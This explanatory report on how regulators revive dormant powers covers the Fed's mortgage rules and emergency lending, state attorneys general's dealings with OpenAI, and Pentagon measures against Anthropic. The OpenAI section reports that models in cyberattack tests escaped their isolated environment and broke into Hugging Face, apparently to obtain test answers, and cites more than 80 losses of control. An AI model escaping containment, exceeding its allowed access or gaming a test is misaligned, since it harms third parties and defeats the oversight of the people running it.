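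In 2000 the Fed held hearings, and its staff proposed a rule against making any mortgage solely on the value of the house, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Senior officials rejected the proposal and in December 2001 made a narrower change. They lowered the interest test to 8 points, the minimum the law allowed, and counted a much-criticised kind of credit insurance as part of a loan's cost. Lenders largely abandoned the insurance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* describes how they also adjusted their other terms to stay below the new limits. In 2005 HOEPA covered about 36,000 loans, less than half of one per cent of that year's refinancing and home-improvement loans. Subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, made up about a fifth of new mortgages that year.

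The Fed did use its broad power, but only on a small part of the market, much as New York's attorneys general had used the Martin Act against boiler rooms.

The theory of fire alarms explains how information reaches people in authority, but the Fed already had the information. Complaints reached it for years, many through an advisory council that it had set up for the purpose. Patricia McCoy, a law professor who sat on the council, said that officials dismissed stories about individual borrowers unless someone could prove a problem that threatened the whole system. Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center asked at a Fed meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" States heard the same complaints and responded with their own laws and lawsuits, until federal banking regulators ruled that many lenders were exempt from state law.

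The Fed issued its broad rule in July 2008, under a new chairman, Ben Bernanke. It required lenders to verify that subprime borrowers could repay, much as the staff had proposed eight years earlier. The subprime market had shut down a year before, and the rule did not take effect until October 2009.

In January 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crash, blamed the Fed for a "pivotal failure" to stop the flow of toxic mortgages. It rejected the view that regulators had lacked authority: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." McCoy (2009) had told a House committee much the same.

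Fed officials gave several reasons for holding back. Alan Greenspan, chairman until 2006, feared that banning certain products would cut off credit to people who had long struggled to get it. He also thought incomplete examinations would be dangerous because they would give lenders an undeserved seal of approval. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, worried that a broad rule would stop honest loans and a detailed one would be easy to evade. Alvarez also told the commission that in the 1990s and early 2000s officials assumed the market should police itself.

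Greenspan also cited a lack of resources, but this is the weakest of the reasons, because the Fed funds itself with interest from its government bonds and does not have to ask Congress for money. Belief seems to have mattered more than budget at the Fed, and more than it did at the FTC, which had lost nearly half its staff.

It is less certain that earlier use would have prevented the crash. Sheila Bair, who chaired the federal agency that insures bank deposits, thought strict lending standards for everyone were the "one bullet" that might have prevented it. But *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011) argued that the majority had concentrated too much on American regulation. Large German banks also took on too much American housing risk, and banks failed across Europe, where Greenspan had no authority. This weakens the claim that the Fed could have averted the crisis,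 but the Fed still chose not to act, and Bernanke later conceded that HOEPA, though "far from the ideal tool", was probably the best one available.

### Emergency loans over one weekend

Four months before the mortgage rule, the Fed, under the same chairman, revived a much older power in a few days. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added in 1932 at the Fed's request, lets it lend to businesses outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". By 1936 the Fed had made only 123 loans under the section, worth $1.5 million in all, partly because it charged these borrowers more than it charged banks. Wheelock, in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, writes that the section then "lay dormant" for 70 years. The Fed authorised its use in 1966 and 1969 but made no loans. Officials still knew about the power, since Congress amended it in 1991, according to the Minneapolis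 Fed's *Lender of More Than Last Resort*.

On Friday, March 14, 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns was running out of cash. The Fed lent it $12.9 billion, which Bear Stearns repaid with interest on Monday, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. By Sunday night, JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy Bear Stearns, supported by a $28.82 billion Fed loan, and the Fed had opened a standing facility for other large investment firms. The Congressional Research Service (2008) called the facility a major departure because such firms had never been able to borrow routinely and directly from the Fed. Lending under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act reached $710 billion that November.

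Emergency lending is not an enforcement power, but comparing it with mortgage regulation helps show when a crisis can revive an old law quickly. Congress had made a crisis a condition for using section 13(3), so the panic met that condition and gave the Fed a reason to act. Lending required a vote of the Fed's board, while a mortgage rule required public notice and comment. The firms concerned also wanted the loans, whereas mortgage lenders would have fought a rule, with support from borrowers and politicians while house prices rose.

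Timing also mattered. An emergency loan is useful during a panic, but a lending standard is useful only before the bad loans are made, when no crisis is pressing anyone to act. In this respect, most enforcement powers are more like lending standards.

Congress thought the Fed had been too cautious in using its mortgage powers under HOEPA, and gave them to the new CFPB. It also restricted the Fed's emergency lending under section 13(3), because it thought the Fed had gone too far in rescuing Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG, even though the loans made no losses. Since 2010 the Fed has not been allowed to use this power to rescue an individual firm, and has needed the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency programme. It still used section 13(3) again in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets.

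### What a list of famous cases leaves out

People who study revived powers usually start with the revivals, such as Northern Securities, Merrill Lynch and Ripple. These cases come to mind because officials acted, while a crisis that officials ignored leaves no case to study. This is selection bias, because cases are chosen by the outcome they are meant to explain.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose officials hold an unused power over each of 20 industries for 20 years, and a crisis occurs in 40 of those 400 industry-years.

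| | Power revived | Power left unused | Share revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 crisis years | 8 | 32 | 20 per cent |
| 360 quiet years | 4 | 356 | 1.1 per cent |

In this example, eight of the twelve revivals had a crisis behind them, but officials did nothing in four crises out of five. A historian who studied only the revivals might therefore wrongly conclude that a crisis usually leads a regulator to act. A crisis still makes a revival about 18 times as likely in any one year.

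Overlooking quiet revivals can also exaggerate how much a crisis raises the chance of revival. The European Commission's use of interim measures against Broadcom, for example, would have been easy to overlook if Broadcom had settled before the order. If historians had missed another 14 quiet revivals, the revival rate in quiet years would be 5 per cent, and a crisis would make revival only four times as likely.

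Crises that did not lead to enforcement are easy to find. Federal officials brought no Sherman Act suit for almost three years at the height of the great merger wave, and complaints about subprime loans went on for most of a decade. A subtler problem is that people often call an event a crisis only after the government has treated it as one. Hail and his co-authors partly avoid this by identifying scandals from newspapers, but newspaper coverage also follows what regulators do.

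The best-supported finding is that a change of official can revive or end enforcement while the law stays the same. Baker and colleagues started from an assassination, and Mehta and colleagues from politicians leaving their posts, so neither chose events because enforcement had changed. Weingast and Moran also avoided selecting only successes, although they picked the FTC because it was notorious. The evidence supports a link between scandals and rules for a few post-war decades. Banner's evidence on crashes is suggestive, but six falls in English prices are too few to measure how often a crash leads to action. Complaints alone have the weakest record as a trigger, since the subprime complaints were not enough even though they were numerous, specific and public.

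### Building a fair test

A fair test would start from every enforcement power that an agency or a group of states held in a given year, rather than from a list of cases, and follow each power until officials made serious use of it or the study ended. For every year, researchers would record whether a new official had taken charge, whether evidence of wrongdoing was already public, and whether there was a crisis. They would have to define a crisis by measures independent of the government's response, such as bankruptcies or a fall in share prices. They could then estimate how each condition changed the chance that an idle power would come back into use in a given year.

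Such a study would need many powers. If each idle power had a 1 per cent chance of revival each year, following 200 of them for 40 years would yield about 66 revivals. Following the 70 or so laws that give the FTC duties would yield about 23, which is too few to separate the effect of a new chairman from that of a scandal when the two occur together.

State attorneys general offer the best way to separate the effect of a scandal from the effect of a new official. The fifty officials enforce broadly similar consumer protection laws, most face election on fixed dates, and a national scandal reaches all of them at once. If new attorneys general act on a scandal more often than those already in office, the official matters as well as the scandal. Differences in who can sue complicate the comparison. Texas and Illinois have similar biometric data laws, but only the attorney general can sue under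 the Texas law, while individuals can sue under the Illinois one.

Even in a well-designed study, it would be hard to tell an abandoned power from one that still deters firms, because few agencies collect figures on how often companies break the laws that those agencies do not enforce.

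## State attorneys general and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation and has its headquarters in San Francisco. The attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore had authority over it under charity law, which officials rarely have over a technology company. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California used that authority to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. In 2026, dozens of attorneys general investigated the company, mostly over consumer protection, and by late November at least eleven states had sued it.

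### Why charitable assets must stay charitable

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and the proceeds of any sale must serve the same purpose. The people a charity is meant to help are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue when directors stray, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California gives its attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. This includes supervising nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business in the state.

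The best-known precedent is the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit parent still existed. Consumer groups objected, and the state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, rejected the argument. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Another health plan, Health Net, had put $300 million into a foundation when it converted in 1992.

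Money was a reasonable substitute in those cases because a foundation can pay for clinics no matter who sells the insurance. OpenAI's mission is harder to replace with money. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits everyone, and that includes developing it safely. A foundation with billions of dollars but no say over the models could not do much to make their development safe.

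Officials had continued to use their power over charities, but on other targets. A spokesman for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that intervention "does not happen often" in Delaware and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that people saw the state as fairly hands-off with both nonprofits and businesses.

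### OpenAI's first plan and its opponents

OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit subsidiary since 2019. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that the company wanted to change this arrangement. That December, OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would give up control and become a large grant-maker. Not For Private Gain, a campaign supported by former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, later pointed out that the nonprofit's planned work had no explicit connection to AI safety.

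The consumer group Public Citizen had already urged Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status in early 2024, and it wrote again after Elon Musk sued the company, according to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. In December Meta asked Bonta to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would otherwise enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began making money (CalMatters, 2025). Meta competes with OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to oppose the conversion, but its argument is sound under charity law.

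In spring 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable funds were back in nonprofit hands. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* estimated that up to $300 billion was at stake. Investors had just valued the whole company at that figure, and outside investors had a legitimate claim to much of it, so $300 billion was an upper limit on the value of the charitable assets.

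Bonta's office was already asking OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Jennings hired a New York law firm and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis. Lawyers for both states argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring, so a payout on the Blue Cross model would not be enough.

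In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would remain in control and that its board had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. Both officials had been in office for years and no crisis had occurred, but OpenAI now needed their cooperation. Investors had made part of their money conditional on the restructuring, and an attorney general who objected in court could have delayed it past the investors' deadlines.

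### Musk's suit and who may enforce the purpose

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, argued that a donor could also hold the charity to its purpose. A donor who gives money outright ordinarily has no say in how a charity spends it, but Musk said his gifts came with conditions.

Bonta tried to stay out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had named him in the suit, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). In April his office declined to join on Musk's side because it did not see how the action served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). The office was investigating OpenAI's conversion at the time, so its refusal is weak evidence about the merits of Musk's complaint. Musk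 was building a rival AI company, and an official who acts for the public has good reason not to join a competitor's case. Delaware also stayed out, but disclosed its own review in a brief to the court.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while Musk's suit went on, but she let the case go to trial in January 2026, so a donor could get further than the usual rule suggests. Three weeks before the trial opened that spring, OpenAI asked the attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The trial did not undo the restructuring, and in November 2026 the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation still had the form that Bonta and Jennings had accepted.

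Musk's suit did make public evidence over which the attorneys general had negotiated in private. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to revisit his deal because of that evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Private plaintiffs in Illinois had similarly helped Texas by exposing how Facebook's face recognition worked.

### The letters on user safety

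While the revised plan was under review, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI. Their son had died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. On August 25, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Meta and other companies that it would hold them accountable if they knowingly harmed children.

Bonta and Jennings sent a separate letter on September 5. They cited the boy's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and wrote that the safeguards in place "did not work". According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement. They were treating a consumer safety problem as a question of charity law. The other attorneys general could only threaten to sue later, but Bonta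 and Jennings were already deciding whether to oppose a transaction.

Bonta said later that month that he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). The letter had only a slight effect on the final terms, in which OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" without naming a measure or a standard.

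### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation and received about 26 per cent of its value. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put that stake at $130 billion, roughly 40 times what the Blue Cross conversion had produced. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest version of the terms.

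| Subject | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|
| Board appointments | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Most must be independent. Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors must sit on the nonprofit's board only. |
| Safety | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits. A nonprofit committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. |
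| Notice | The nonprofit must tell California 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. |
| Information | The company must publish a yearly report on its mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. |

The notice duty gives the attorney general time to react but not a veto. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, and the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. A future attorney general who objected to that decision would have three weeks to prepare a challenge, and the nonprofit would pay for any outside experts needed.

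Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his legal rights. Either side can take a dispute to the superior court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

### What the critics thought missing

CalMatters found unanswered questions about how the foundation would stay independent of the company it was supposed to control. At the time of the deal, every director of the company also sat on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on both. Directors who serve on both boards could hardly be expected to challenge their own decisions. To address this, the agreement calls for yearly training on the duties owed to each board and one more independent director within a year.

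Ten months later OpenAI had not named that director. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaign also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Kolter's committee is made up of part-time directors. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company defines the "safety and security" decisions that the committee may block.

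The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits. Under the cap, profits above the limit would have gone to the nonprofit if OpenAI became enormously valuable. The nonprofit instead received a large fixed stake, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how likely one thinks it is that OpenAI will become that valuable, a possibility OpenAI took seriously in its founding mission.

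The committee has nonetheless used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that requests for more data had held up others. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but considered the safety terms an important remnant of the old structure. The attorneys general won a good deal compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control, but most of what they won preserved powers the nonprofit already had. The committee's authority to stop a release, for example, dates from a board decision of September 2024.

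### Consumer protection takes over

Charity law was of no use to most other states, but their attorneys general could enforce consumer protection laws, which broadly ban deceptive business practices and apply to any company with customers in the state. In June 2026 Florida brought what its attorney general called the first state suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

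That month 42 attorneys general were also jointly investigating OpenAI. On June 12 New York served the company with a subpoena for records on advertising, how it keeps users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion. New York's Martin Act would cover what OpenAI told investors, but the subpoena covered the subjects of a consumer case. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

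### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days.

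OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected and reported the intrusion. Hugging Face said that the agents had reached five customer datasets but none of its other customer-facing products, so the direct damage was limited. The episode caused alarm because of what it revealed about OpenAI's control of its tests. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had on June 27 linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that they need not be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity brought down one of OpenAI's own servers. The company repaired it and was testing again three days later.

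Thirteen days after the disclosure, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman. All were Republicans, and Brenna Bird of Iowa signed first. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion until it could show it could run such tests safely. They thought OpenAI might have broken the law, and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy, but named no particular statute.

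A letter of this kind cannot compel a company to act, though a company that destroyed records after receiving it could face sanctions in a later lawsuit. Stopping the tests as requested would also leave a company knowing less about the models it was about to release, because companies run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. The attorneys general recognised this to some extent, since they asked only for a pause until the tests were safe.

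### Alabama's subpoena

Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, was the first to follow the letter with a formal demand. His office issued a subpoena on August 20 and announced it four days later as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). The subpoena cites only the section of that Act that lets the attorney general demand records.

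The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, which cover everything relating to the intrusion, any other time an OpenAI model entered a computer without permission, and the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those employees are the best witnesses to what managers knew, but employees who expect the company to hand over their names may hesitate to raise concerns in the future. The August letter, which Marshall had signed, asked OpenAI to protect such people from retaliation.

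The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out that none of the requests concerns consumers in Alabama. The obvious objection for OpenAI to raise is that the law is about deceiving customers, and the victim of the intrusion was another company in another state. Marshall's best answer would be that OpenAI's statements about safety reached Alabamians who used ChatGPT, and that the tests are evidence of whether those statements were true. OpenAI had until September 14 to reply, and said it would share a technical report with the authorities and the public. It published a report on August 26.

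### From inquiries to lawsuits

On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states had the same lawyers, and long passages of the suits were identical. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the main charge as a false promise of safety, illustrated by cases in which ChatGPT had encouraged violence, suicide or delusions. Some states added privacy claims over children's data. The suits mention the Hugging Face intrusion as further evidence, but only Iowa made OpenAI's testing of agents a separate count.

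Many of the claims follow those that states had brought against Meta over social media, which ended in a large settlement in August 2026. As with face recognition in Texas, the easiest legal theory to reuse was one that had already produced a settlement. The suits also came three weeks before elections in which several of the attorneys general were candidates. Texas sued in October too, under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

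| 2026 | Office | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | Deceptive practices | Suit against OpenAI and Altman |
| June 12 | New York, within a 42-state inquiry | Subpoena on consumer protection subjects | OpenAI said it was cooperating |
| August 3 | 15 states led by Iowa | Consumer and privacy laws in general terms | Eight of the 15 have sued, Florida before the letter |
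| August 20 | Alabama | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Answers due September 14 |
| September 30 | California | Investigative subpoena | Suit on November 16 |
| October 14 | Eight states | Consumer protection, with some privacy claims | Suits in eight state courts |
| October | Texas | Consumer protection | Suit against OpenAI and Altman |
| Reported November 2 | Delaware | Investigative subpoena | Inquiry under way |

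Delaware's subpoena came a year after Jennings accepted the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Her office can investigate both as an enforcer of consumer law and as the guardian of the nonprofit's purpose. The second role would let her ask, as Alabama could not, whether the directors considered only the mission when they decided how to run the tests.

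### California's suit

Bonta opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued on November 16. His main claim is that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also lists similar intrusions discovered later, including into foreign government databases that held health information.

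He relied on two general laws, neither specific to charities or AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each Californian misled by the safety claims, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The suit also seeks refunds, the surrender of profits and orders to change OpenAI's practices, which probably matter most for a company of this size.

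Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It fits the intrusion better than consumer law does because it protects people who never bought anything from OpenAI. Its reach is disputed. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance order against makers of lead paint, who later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids and left it to legislators to extend the doctrine to the sale of products. Nobody has yet tested the doctrine on the training of an AI model, so Bonta is using an old power in a way that requires a new reading of it.

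OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems. But another company's failure does not make OpenAI's statements true, and Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's incident was the most serious. OpenAI's better defence may be that it has fixed the problem, because a judge has less reason to order a company to end a nuisance it has already ended. Bonta's allegation that incidents continued after July challenges that defence.

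One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, so any penalties Bonta wins from it will come out of charitable assets that he is also responsible for protecting. This may be one reason to ask for court orders and the surrender of the company's profits.

### Access to information before a crisis

An official who relies on subpoenas usually learns of a problem after it has done harm. The official needs grounds for an inquiry, has to guess which records exist, and may wait months while the company's lawyers narrow the request. The 2025 agreement was meant to spare Bonta some of this. OpenAI accepted continuing duties when it wanted his consent, so his office, like a bank examiner, can ask about the company's operations without suspecting wrongdoing, and it can do so every quarter. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda beforehand and supply "timely information". The 21-day notices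 must contain every material fact, and the nonprofit pays for experts to study them.

The agreement seems to have helped at first. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a summary of a POLITICO report in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His investigators obtained a count of more than 80 losses of control, when OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27.

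Yet Bonta still needed a subpoena, and he alleges that OpenAI answered it with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This is partly because of how the agreement was drafted. It requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it lets the company's headquarters leave California, but it contains no express duty to report that a model has escaped a test. Its notice terms suit the question in 2025, which was who would own and control a charity. The information terms also give Bonta's staff less power than a bank examiner has, because OpenAI decides what to bring to a meeting and the staff have no right to inspect its records themselves.

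Cooperation also becomes harder once a lawsuit is likely, since whatever a company volunteers may end up in the complaint. Alabama, which had no agreement or regular meetings with OpenAI, subpoenaed the company almost six weeks before Bonta did. He may have waited because he was already getting answers, or because a working relationship made him patient. An agreement requiring OpenAI to report each loss of control within a few days would have removed the need to choose between cooperation and a subpoena. The California and Delaware attorneys general could have asked for one in October 2025, when OpenAI still needed their consent.

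## Federal security powers used against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, the year that states sued OpenAI, federal officials used two national security powers against one of its main competitors, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two procurement laws that Congress had written mainly to guard against spies and saboteurs. In June the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before any foreign national used its two newest models. Officials had previously used the first kind of power on foreign suppliers and the second on exports of computer chips.

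### Two laws on risky suppliers

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts on national security grounds. The Pentagon made two such findings against Anthropic under laws that define the risk differently.

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons. There must be a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, notify Congress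 and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but he does not have to hear from the supplier.

Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also applies to other agencies. Under section 4713, the risk can come from "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can delay both if an urgent security interest requires immediate action. Only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in the Microsoft case, can review an exclusion under this law.

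Officials had rarely used either law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that they had given the label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to receive it.

### The dispute over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and fire on targets without a human decision.

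In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses," and on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier. This account follows the largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

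The Pentagon thought that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Its concern became more concrete after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about Claude's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company's questions made him doubt whether Claude would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before it acted against the company that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

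On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes senators who called the government's position "incoherent and extreme".

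Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### Paperwork after the announcement

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced it. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received his letters on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The department's chief information officer then gave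 its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Neither law let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, and the government did not defend the ban as he had worded it. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* adds that, under section 3252, contractors with a general licence for Claude could even use it to write software for military systems.

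By then more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) is more doubtful about the harm, noting that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. But a court had suspended most of the measures by late March, so the growth does not show what they would have cost if they had stayed in force.

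### The California judgment

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California over section 3252 and the two public orders, and one in Washington over section 4713. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but she objected to the measures that went further than that.

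The evidence did not support Michael's main fear. Anthropic showed that a Claude model does not change once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government did not dispute this. It relied instead on a narrower worry, that a future version might contain hidden changes that testing would miss.

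Lin then asked why officials had acted. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's ideology in their posts. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had failed to show that it would have acted the same way without it.

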